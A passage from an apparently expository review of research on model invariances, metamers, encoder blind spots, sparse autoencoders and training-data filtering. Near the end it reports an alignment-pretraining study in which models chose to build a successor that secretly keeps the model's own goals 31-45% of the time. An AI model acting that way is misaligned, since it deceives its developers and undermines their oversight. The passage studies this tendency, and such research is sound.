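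The method still depends on a person recognising what a group of pictures has in common. Shah and colleagues partly automated this step by using CLIP to suggest words for each group, such as "yellow" and "lemon" for the yellow birds. But CLIP also fails to detect some features, and it is unlikely to name those.

### Crops and texture

Webs and polka dots are patterns, and an earlier experiment had linked random crops to a reliance on patterns. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. People usually classify such pictures by shape. The researchers defined a network's "shape bias" as the percentage of pictures it classified by shape, out of those it classified by either shape or texture. They suspected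 that random crops make shape less useful, because a crop often cuts off part of an object's outline but still shows its texture.

They trained four networks with random crops, and again with fixed crops from the centre of each picture:

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Accuracy, random crops | Accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
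| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random crops lowered the shape bias of every network and raised its accuracy. A network that labels the knife an elephant has failed to respond to a change of shape, so a developer could introduce this insensitivity just by seeking higher accuracy. All four networks still relied mostly on texture without random crops, however, so crops are only part of the cause.

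This doesn't contradict Bouchacourt and colleagues' finding that augmentation contributes little to invariance, because none of the alterations they tested set shape against texture.

Other augmentations can reverse the preference for texture. Hermann and colleagues combined colour distortion, blur and noise with milder crops and longer training, which raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%. Its accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They also found that the later layers of networks contain more information about shape than the final answers reflect. At least part of the insensitivity to shape therefore occurs because the network doesn't use information it still has.

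Hermann and colleagues designed a test for a hypothesis about texture. Shah and colleagues found similar cues without starting from a hypothesis, which makes it less likely that either result is an artefact of the method. However, Shah and colleagues' approach took far more compute.

### When retraining is too expensive

For the animal comparison, Shah and colleagues trained 120,000 models in each of the two ways. For the bird comparison, they trained 50,000 in each way and found that 5,000 gave very similar datamodels. Training even that many models is feasible only for small networks.

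Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, repeated the crop experiment on three sets of small pictures. They measured accuracy by class with 112 models, where the original design would have needed 1,860. They used four runs per setting instead of 20, because further runs hardly changed the average accuracy. They also changed the crop in larger steps. This was enough to reveal large differences between classes of clothing. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when crops removed 36% of the picture's height and width, whereas accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when crops removed 10% and was near zero at 43%. Four runs may be too few to detect smaller effects.

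A developer who can train only one extra model can follow the advice of Kirichenko and colleagues to train it with milder augmentation and compare both kinds of error for each class. Because single runs vary so much, the result is best treated as a list of classes to examine more closely.

Large language models are too expensive for most researchers to train even twice. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the cost by running ten experiments in one training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model, on 210 billion tokens, changed 1.8% of the data, and compared the results of all ten experiments with the original model. In one experiment they added benchmark questions with their answers. Questions that appeared four times raised the model's score on them by about 1 point, and questions that appeared 144 times raised it by 19 points. They also developed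 a test for whether one experiment affects another's result, and found that such effects were negligible.

This approach suits changes to a small part of the data, such as putting back a sample of the documents that a filter removed. It does not suit a choice that affects every example, such as the tokenizer. A single run also cannot show how much the results vary by chance.

Another option is to estimate the effect of a step without retraining at all. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, do this for whole stages of training, such as pretraining or fine-tuning. They define a stage's effect as

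τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₀),

where γ measures the model's behaviour on input x, θ stands for the finished model's parameters, and θ₀ for the parameters it would have had if the updates of that stage had never happened. Nobody has θ₀, so they approximate it. They start with the change that one update made to the parameters and follow it through all later updates. In the simplest case, with a single parameter, each later update multiplies the change by 1 − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the loss. With η = 0.1 and H = 2, the factor is 0.8, so about 11% of the change remains after ten updates. Adding up the remaining changes from every update in the stage, and multiplying by the sensitivity of γ to the parameters, gives the estimate.

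Zhang and colleagues used this method to identify stages that had introduced misleading cues in image classification and toxic text detection. But the approximation is designed for small changes, and leaving out a whole stage may be a large one. It also estimates the effect of removing a stage, while an auditor may want to know the effect of using different crops in that stage.

Data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour depends on its training examples, has a similar limit. *MAGIC* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the training data vary and the learning algorithm, including settings such as the learning rate, stays fixed. Such a method can estimate the effect of removing some pictures from the training set. To compare two ways of cropping, a developer still has to train at least one model each way, then estimate and compare their attributions, as Shah and colleagues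 did.

That comparison would be more practical if attribution took less compute. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) needs only a handful of models to match the performance of methods that need thousands. Two papers from September 2026 try to reduce the compute further. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to do this when there are many predictions to explain, as in a comparison like Shah and colleagues', which requires a datamodel for every test picture. *Traceprop* (2026) records the necessary information while the model trains, whereas other methods have to go through the whole training set once or twice more afterwards, which can take more compute than the fine-tuning itself. The developer has to switch on this recording before training starts, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

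Attribution estimates that need little compute can look convincing for the wrong reasons. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution methods could find the cause of a behaviour planted in a small language model during reinforcement learning, where the true cause was known. A control method that ranked training steps only by gradient size, using no information about the behaviour, did more than four times better than chance. In two of three training runs, it equalled or beat the best method that used such information. Other results varied between runs. An auditor who uses attribution should therefore include such a control and, where possible, confirm the result by retraining a small model or editing inputs.

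An auditor can check whether an augmentation preserves the labels of each class without training any models. Balestriero and colleagues tested six trained ImageNet networks on cropped pictures. On average, accuracy held up until a crop kept less than about 30% of the picture. For some classes it held up with only 8% of the picture, while for others it began to fall at around 50%. The check cannot establish how training on such crops affected a model, but it identifies the classes for which the usual settings are most likely to produce misleading examples.

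## Searching for invariances that nobody has named, from 2023

Shah and colleagues found the spider webs and polka dots without guessing them first, but they had to train hundreds of thousands of small networks. An auditor often has one finished model and no means of retraining it. Since 2023, researchers have developed ways to search for inputs that such a model treats as the same, without deciding in advance which difference to test.

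### Building a metamer from noise

The reversible network of 2018 could produce metamers by running backwards. Most networks can't do this, so Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for metamers instead. For an image network, the search works like this:

1. Pass a photograph through the trained network and record all its activations, A, at one stage.
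2. Start a new image as random noise and record its activations, A′, at the same stage.
3. Compute the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖.
4. Work out how each pixel affects the mismatch, and change the pixels slightly to reduce it. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat for 24,000 steps, halving the largest allowed change every 3,000 steps.

The search does not favor images that resemble the photograph or images that differ from it. If the activations at that stage determine what a dog looks like, the noise has to turn into a dog; otherwise, the image can stay noisy. An image that matches the photograph at one stage also matches it at every later stage.

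The match is never exact, so the researchers applied two checks. The activations for the metamer and the photograph had to be more alike, on three measures, than those for randomly paired natural images, and the network had to give both the same class. The first check is lenient, but most matches far exceeded it, with correlations close to 1. The remaining variation in match quality did not predict whether people could recognise a metamer.

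Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give a formula for how much freedom such a search has. If the input has d numbers, and small changes to it can alter the activations in r independent ways, then the input can move in

d − r

independent directions without changing the activations. Take a layer that turns three numbers into two, x₁ + x₂ and x₃. Here d is 3 and r is 2, and the one free direction is to raise x₁ while lowering x₂ by the same amount. If a ReLU follows and x₃ is negative, small changes to x₃ have no effect either, so there are two free directions. Every image classifier has many free directions, and this is no fault in itself. The question is whether moving along them changes what the picture shows.

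### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, clock and oven. Online participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

The researchers tested ten image networks, five of them pretrained on datasets larger than ImageNet. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original photographs. Human recognition fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks classified these metamers as reliably as the photographs.

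Two networks trained to recognise speech gave a similar result. Participants heard a two-second clip and chose the word in the middle from 793 options, so a guess would be right about 0.1% of the time. Recognition dropped sharply for metamers from the networks' late stages, which sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues then tested several changes to training and architecture:

| Change | People's recognition of the image metamers |
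|---|---|
| Self-supervised training | Still approached chance at the final stages |
| Training on pictures with altered textures | No detectable improvement |
| Training on small random changes | No benefit like that of adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clearly better, but still worse than for photographs |
| Filters that reduce aliasing | Much better at middle stages, little better at the final ones |

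The second row suggests that reliance on texture doesn't explain the problem. The random and adversarial changes were equally large, so the benefit must come from their direction.

This benefit is compatible with the digit experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, in which adversarial training made models ignore changes that people noticed, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on the other. The digit experiments measured final answers after limited changes to an image, while metamers match the original's activations across a whole layer and can differ from the original image without limit.

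A network's robustness score also does not predict how well people recognise its metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of final-stage metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but people recognised metamers from the version with less aliasing much more often.

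### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50, even though they had learned similar tasks. Across networks and stages, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised.

Recognising objects therefore doesn't require most of these invariances, since another network can do the task without them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by searching for images that match several networks at once. Late-stage metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but some of the shared ones looked natural. The result also suggests that an auditor can save money by showing metamers to other networks before paying people to look at them.

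Like the altered digits, noisy metamers may never reach a deployed system. A metamer also differs from its original in so many ways that one can rarely tell which difference the network ignores. Passing the test also proves little, because a network that merely copied its input would pass.

Metamers don't show which pipeline step caused an invariance, either. Feather and colleagues could attribute an improvement to adversarial training because they had comparable networks trained without it. Someone who finds strange metamers in a downloaded model needs to compare retrained versions of it to learn which step caused them.

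### Metamers of graphs and of people

Xu and colleagues applied the search to graph neural networks, which can, for example, sort papers by topic using their words and citations. They started from random features or random connections and adjusted them until the activations matched those of a real graph. People can't judge at a glance whether two large graphs mean the same thing, so the researchers used a score:

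CS = S·M + (1 − S)(1 − M).

S is the similarity between the original graph and its metamer, and M is the share of items that keep their predicted class. If the features have a similarity of only 0.1 but every prediction stays the same, the score is 0.1, which indicates too much invariance. Xu and colleagues found extreme invariance in several standard designs, and changes to architecture and training only partly reduced it. A low score is a reason to look for a blind spot, but it doesn't establish that the correct answer changed, because two papers with very different wording can belong to the same topic.

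*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) reverses the search to find pictures that people can't tell apart. Its system changes a photograph along directions taken from a low, middle or high layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50. A participant sees the original and the changed picture, then one of the two again, and says which it was. The system uses each answer to choose the size of the next change, gradually finding the point where people begin to notice.

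People were less sensitive to changes in the network's low-level features than in its high-level ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well at low levels. Feather and colleagues had found the largest mismatch at late stages, but they measured differences that networks ignore and people notice, whereas this experiment measured differences that people miss. A map of the changes people miss could help an auditor decide which insensitivities are harmless, though some changes that people can't see still matter. Compression traces, for instance, can help identify AI-generated images.

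### Searching for pairs on which two encoders disagree

Another approach searches natural examples for pairs of inputs that the encoder under test represents almost identically but a reference encoder distinguishes. Using natural examples makes it easier to describe what the model missed.

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, searched for unnamed invariances in CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators use to process prompts. They compared every pair of captions in a collection and discarded pairs that scored as similar under a reference encoder. They gave GPT-4 the 150 remaining pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and asked it what general types of failure the pairs showed. Then they had GPT-4 write new pairs of each type and checked whether CLIP encoded those similarly too.

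GPT-4 named 14 types of failure from two collections. These included ignoring negation, ignoring differences in number, and ignoring quantifiers, such as "a few" versus "many" books on a shelf. For 12 of the 14, at least half of the new pairs passed the researchers' threshold for high CLIP similarity. Without the 150 pairs, GPT-4 named only 2 of the 14, so most of the list came from the search and not from GPT-4's training.

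The researchers also gave 100 of the new pairs to image generators. For 80% of the pairs, at least one of the two pictures was wrong, compared with about 20% for pairs produced in the same way from randomly chosen captions. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced the prompts.

CLIP may not have caused all the errors. DeepFloyd, a generator that encodes prompts with T5, failed on 71% of a small set of prompts found by searching CLIP. Tong and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training data may share blind spots. Another possibility is that generators have trouble drawing such scenes even when the encoder keeps the information.

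In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and other colleagues then collected pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. For each pair, a person identified a visible difference and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing would score 25%. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that, which is possible because a model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets no credit. GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. GPT-4 sorted the missed differences into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, colour and viewpoint.

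Such a search can find only pairs that the reference encoder separates. If neither encoder separates a left arrow from a right arrow, the search will miss that pair. Selecting pairs this way also favours the reference encoder in later comparisons. An early version of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, scored 5.5% on the pairs with CLIP's output alone and 16.7% when the researchers also gave it DINOv2's output. The gain may be smaller on other pictures, since they had selected these pairs because DINOv2 separates them.

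Scores for single patterns are also unreliable. A companion test for CLIP-type encoders has 15 pairs per pattern, so *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns that one pair moves a score by 6.67 points. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, two CLIP versions that differ mainly in image resolution scored 53.3% and 20.0% on colour, a difference of only five pairs. The researchers found that LLaVA-1.5 tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7, but nine scores this noisy are weak evidence that the encoder causes the failures.

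### Details missing from the summary but present in the patches

CLIP can give two pictures nearly the same representation and still encode the difference between them. Li, Koh and Du (2024) tested this in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* by comparing CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses a frozen CLIP encoder. Both models had to match two pictures with two captions, such as a mug to the left of a plate and a mug to the right of it. CLIP matched both pictures correctly in 1.9% of cases and LLaVA-1.5 in 93.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. On the MMVP pairs, CLIP scored 14.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.0%.

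The encoder's weights were identical, so its output must still have contained the information about left and right. CLIP's encoder produces one summary of the whole picture and 576 other representations, one for each patch. CLIP compares only the summary with the caption, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives the patch representations. A version of LLaVA-1.5 that Li and colleagues trained on only the summary scored 8.7% on one left-right test, while a version trained the same way on the patch representations scored 68.9%. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data did not help.

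An image search engine that stores only the summaries may therefore miss differences between left and right that a chatbot with the same encoder can detect. Similarity scores are a rough guide for other reasons too. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) points out that a language model can extract nonlinear information that a similarity score doesn't reflect. According to *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026), many pictures of the same class are less similar to each other in SigLIP and SigLIP 2 than some pictures of different classes. A disagreement between encoders is best treated as a sign of a possible invariance, which the auditor then tests for in the whole system.

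### Results for newer models

Models have improved greatly on MMVP. *Visual-OPSD* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 77.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 84.7% for GPT-4o and 86.3% for GPT-5. These percentages fit counts out of 300 questions, not 150 pairs, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2024 scores. GPT-5's score corresponds to 41 errors, which could be spread over 21 to 41 pairs, so it answered both questions correctly in between 73% and 86% of pairs. Even 73% is far above GPT-4V's score, which was below 46%.

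Better encoders may be part of the reason. *AppCon-Bench* (2026), which tests how models perceive materials, suggests this by comparing Qwen3-VL, whose encoder is based on SigLIP 2, with an older LLaVA model based on CLIP. Additional training can also repair some of the failures. The method in *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) raised one CLIP encoder's score on the companion test by 14.1 points.

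Some of the nine patterns are still difficult. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 79.7% on mirror perception and 65.4% on colour, but only 27.5% on counting. The low counting score is a reason to look for a blind spot, and paired tests could establish whether there is one. The score alone cannot establish this, because the questions did not come from a search for encoder disagreements and a wrong count can arise at any point between the pixels and the answer.

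### Invariant directions in language models

For text, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, search a model's internal representations for directions that respond to meaning but not to wording. They give the model a sentence, several paraphrases of it and several sentences with other meanings, and record how far each one moves the representation. They then solve

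S_sc v = λ S_sp v,

where S_sc summarises the movements caused by changes of meaning and S_sp those caused by paraphrases. For each direction v that solves the equation, λ is the ratio of the average squared movements. If changes of meaning give 2.0 along some direction and paraphrases give 0.1, λ is 20, and the direction follows meaning. If the values are 2.0 and 4.0, λ is 0.5, and the direction mostly follows wording.

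Changing the representation along the high-ratio directions affected the models' outputs, which suggests that the models use those directions. The patterns also differed enough between models to identify which model produced a representation. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) looks for a smaller set of such directions that recur across many inputs.

The auditor doesn't have to name a direction but still has to supply the sentences. If none of them changes a dose, the method can't show whether the model ignores doses. The method is therefore less open-ended than a metamer search.

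A different kind of invariance occurs when later layers don't respond to some changes in a model's activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded a Llama model's activations on 200 prompts and found that they varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. It reports that changes along the remaining directions had no measurable effect on the output, so many different internal states can produce the same behaviour, though other prompts might use directions that these 200 did not.

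### Blind spots in the tool

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to study what a language model represents. This second network converts the model's activations into a code, a list of features that are mostly zero for any given input, and then approximately reconstructs the activations from it. The features are often easier to interpret than the activations, but the code can lose distinctions that the model keeps.

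Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, states the condition for having no blind spots as

Stab(G, F) ∩ E = {e}.

G is the set of possible changes to the input, and Stab(G, F) contains those that leave the code F unchanged. E contains the changes that matter for the task, and e means no change. The condition requires every change that matters to alter the code.

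Trained autoencoders rarely give exactly the same code twice, so Balogh measures how far the code moves relative to its length:

D = ‖z′ − z‖/‖z‖,

where z and z′ are the codes before and after the change. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A further measure, the Gini coefficient, describes how unequal these responses are within a group of similar changes. If four negated sentences give responses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the coefficient is 0.5. If all four give 0.1, it is zero, even though the code barely responds to any of them. Balogh therefore also reports the average of the weakest fifth of responses.

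The clearest result comes from a probe trained to tell negated sentences from their originals in Qwen 2.5, a small open model. The probe was tested on sentence patterns it had not been trained on. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen negated sentence above a randomly chosen original, so guessing gives 0.5. It scored 1.00 on the model's own activations and 0.85 on the code of a standard sparse autoencoder. Training the autoencoder with an added penalty for unequal responses raised the score to 0.91. An auditor who searched only the standard code could wrongly conclude that the model itself confuses some negated sentences with their originals.

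The penalty made the weakest responses larger in all three language models that Balogh tested, with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. Two other common training methods for sparse autoencoders left the responses nearly unchanged. But larger responses did not always make a distinction easier to read. On sentences from chest X-ray reports that differed only in "left" and "right", the penalty made a probe less certain for one model and had no clear effect for the other two. The autoencoders were also small, with 4,096 features each, and larger ones might lose less. The penalty needs examples of the changes that matter, so it can protect a distinction that nobody thought to include only if the benefit carries over from similar changes. Balogh found some carry-over, as the weakest responses also grew for kinds of change that the training had not included.

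## Filtering training data by quality and content, from 2023

Removing toxic text from a language model's training data makes the model write less toxic text but also makes it worse at recognising toxicity. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by training 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of two public text collections, C4 and the Pile, that differed in age, subject matter or filtering. C4's original developers had used a word blocklist, but by 2023 most developers filtered web text with classifiers.

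### How a classifier decides what to remove

A content filter identifies text to remove. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API, a classifier trained on forum comments that people had labelled for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity groups. It gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer drops documents that score above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.9 removed 5% of C4, and one of 0.3 removed 39%. The classifier also marks some neutral text as toxic.

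To build a quality filter, developers choose a reference collection they consider good, such as Wikipedia and books, and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. They then drop the pages that least resemble the reference and keep the rest. The quality score measures resemblance to the reference, so medical papers, academic articles and computer code in the Pile scored low.

Quality filters can greatly reduce the training a model needs. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter model matched the baseline score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with as little as 15% of the training tokens. However, Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse at a wide range of tasks, perhaps because the filter's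 quality score only approximates what developers want.

Neither quality scores nor content scores measure which distinctions a document would teach a model. Suppose that one prediction in 10,000 depends on whether a sentence mentions two tablets or twenty, and that ignoring the number adds 1 bit of loss to each of those predictions. Learning the distinction then lowers the average loss by 0.0001 bits. If a filter removes 95% of the relevant sentences, that reduction falls to about 0.000005 bits, and training does almost nothing to make the model learn the distinction.

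### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

To test recognition of toxicity, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same labelled examples and measured its accuracy on new ones, so any systematic differences came from earlier training and had not been removed by fine-tuning. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text and were the worst at identifying toxicity. On every dataset, the best model at identifying toxicity was trained on data put through an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

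Toxicity filters also affected unrelated tasks. Filtering at a threshold of 0.5, which left 76% of C4, lowered average performance on question answering by 2.0%. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller training set may explain this drop, but quality filters also removed data, and the mildest one raised the same average by 2.5%.

Quality filtering made models better at identifying toxicity but also more likely to write toxic text, partly because the classifier rates books highly and books contain a lot of profanity and sexual content. But removing the highest-quality documents also made models more toxic, so the quality score can't fully explain the effect. The scores also didn't predict which subjects would benefit from filtering. Academic and biomedical text scored low, yet the mildest quality filter improved performance most on questions in those fields. An auditor therefore can't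 infer what the model lost just from what a filter was meant to remove.

These experiments measured lost ability, not insensitivity, because they didn't compare matched pairs of inputs.

### Explaining the distinction in the prompt

A paired test can be extended to separate missing knowledge from insensitivity:

1. Choose two questions that differ in one respect and have different correct answers, such as whether it is safe to take two tablets of some medicine or twenty.
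2. Ask the model both questions and compare the answers.
3. Put the same explanation before each question, for example that the limit for this medicine is eight tablets a day, and compare the answers again.

If the model gives both questions the same answer at first but its answers differ correctly after the explanation, it lacked the fact and can respond to the number. If the answers still don't differ, the model is insensitive to the number, at least in this setting. The explanation has to be identical in both prompts, or it could cause the difference itself. Reading about a limit may also make a model more cautious about both questions, so only the difference between the two answers counts.

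Some models can't follow explanations at all. The auditor can check for this with an invented rule of the same form, such as a limit on the number of counters in a board game. If the model applies that rule but not the one about tablets, the problem is specific to tablets. No explanation will help if preprocessing has already deleted the difference, as it does with T5's curly brackets.

None of the filtering studies discussed here ran this test in full, though some ran parts of it.

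### What toxic text adds to a model

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model needs some toxic text in its training data to avoid producing such text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and they trained two models at each percentage.

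As the share of forum posts in the training data rose, the models became better at detecting toxicity, and it also became easier to detect with linear probes. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head, a component that combines information from different words, to separate toxic from harmless text. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% forum posts than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy.

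Their explanation is that a network has limited room for concepts and represents rare ones less distinctly. If v_i is the direction, with length 1, along which a network represents concept i, they define its entanglement as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

If toxicity has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and slang has the direction (1, 0), their dot product is 0.8. Measuring toxicity along its direction will then also pick up a lot of slang, and changing toxicity will change slang too. In a toy network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, patterns from an under-represented source overlapped more, and adding data from that source reduced the overlap. A filter that makes a concept rare could likewise make it harder to distinguish from others, although a four-dimensional network is weak evidence about large models.

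Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads along the direction that separates toxic from harmless text. The table shows average toxicity, from 0 to 100, when the models continued sentences chosen to provoke toxic text:

| Method | C4 only | With 10% forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
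| Instruction in the prompt | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model with forum posts started out more toxic but ended up less toxic under every method. Strong steering made it worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 3.23 compared with 2.88 for the steered C4 model. Weak steering avoided most of this decline and reduced toxicity to 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, while the C4 model needed medium steering to reach 20.4 at a loss of 2.72. The benefit of steering shrank when the share of forum posts rose above 10%.

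Of these experiments, the prompt instruction came closest to the explanation test. It told the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content. This left the C4 model's toxicity almost unchanged on one set of prompts but lowered it from 41.4 to 32.1 on another. The first result could mean that the model had too weak a concept of toxicity to act on the instruction, but the second shows that it could respond at least somewhat. The instruction also didn't explain what makes a remark toxic, and Li and colleagues didn't compare matched pairs of inputs. They measured representations, detection and ease of control, not insensitivity.

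### Removing specialised knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it found that filtering gave models a lasting ignorance of a subject. The researchers removed text about areas of biology that could be misused, and tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

The filter first checks each training document against a blocklist of technical terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. About 92% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. A classifier then checks whether the rest are actually about the unwanted subject. The filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

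O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text for the last part of training in two ways, with a blocklist alone and with the blocklist followed by a classifier. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the documents, and the two stages together removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared almost half of the documents that the blocklist had caught. A developer who skips the classifier as a precaution therefore also removes a lot of ordinary science.

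O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did no better than chance on the unwanted subject when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear drop. Filtering also withstood more than ten times as much further training on the unwanted subject as protections applied after training did. But the researchers warn that removing this much data may affect behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

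They also ran an "open-book" test, using a language model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a non-expert would find hard without a certain passage but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the passage, so they could use facts they had lacked. This suggests that the filter had caused ignorance rather than insensitivity.

Circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject, had a different effect. The models did badly even when given the passage. This looks more like insensitivity, because they received the information but it did not lead them to the right answer.

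Passing the open-book test is still easier than explaining a distinction, because the passage contains the answer and the model may only have to match words. The test also doesn't compare paired inputs. A stricter version would use two passages that differ in one fact and check whether the model's answer changes too.

### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reconcile their result with the findings on toxicity. Facts about a specialised subject are precise and come from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove most of their sources. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge. Insults mostly use words that also occur in harmless text, so a model trained on filtered data can still produce them, but it has fewer examples from which to learn what makes them toxic.

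The researchers present this as speculation, and it fits the experiments so far. But filtering can change some of a model's tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI systems from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They then gave this model and an unfiltered one scenarios with two options, such as building a successor that follows the developers' goals or one that secretly keeps the model's own. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%.

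Adding text worked much better than removing it. Tice and colleagues kept the unfiltered data and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well. This lowered the rate to 9%. On questions from sources not used to write the documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. A model given extra documents about AI systems behaving badly was worse than the unfiltered model at first, but better after both went through the same fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found something similar with forum posts. Tice and colleagues measured how models tend to behave, not whether they had lost an ability or become insensitive to something.

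### Removing words instead of documents

If an article about growing vegetables mentions food poisoning in one sentence, a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the unwanted tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous abilities because models large enough to have those abilities would have been too expensive to train. They aimed to remove medical ability and keep related abilities, especially in biology.

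To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder's features for medical concepts. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they trained a smaller classifier on the labels.

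They used the classifier in two ways. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them during training.

The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, such a model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and many of their answers to common health questions were fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their scores fell slightly on biology questions and stayed the same in other sciences and in the humanities. Stricter thresholds removed more medical ability but also harmed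 other abilities more.

Removing a subject from the training data could make it harder to control how a model responds to questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the models to decline health questions and answer other requests normally. The model trained with token removal declined new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. The model trained with loss masking declined slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

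A model can therefore learn to respond suitably to a subject it knows almost nothing about. Rathi and Radford suggest that it learns to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Making this distinction is easier than recognising toxicity, because toxic remarks consist mostly of familiar words.

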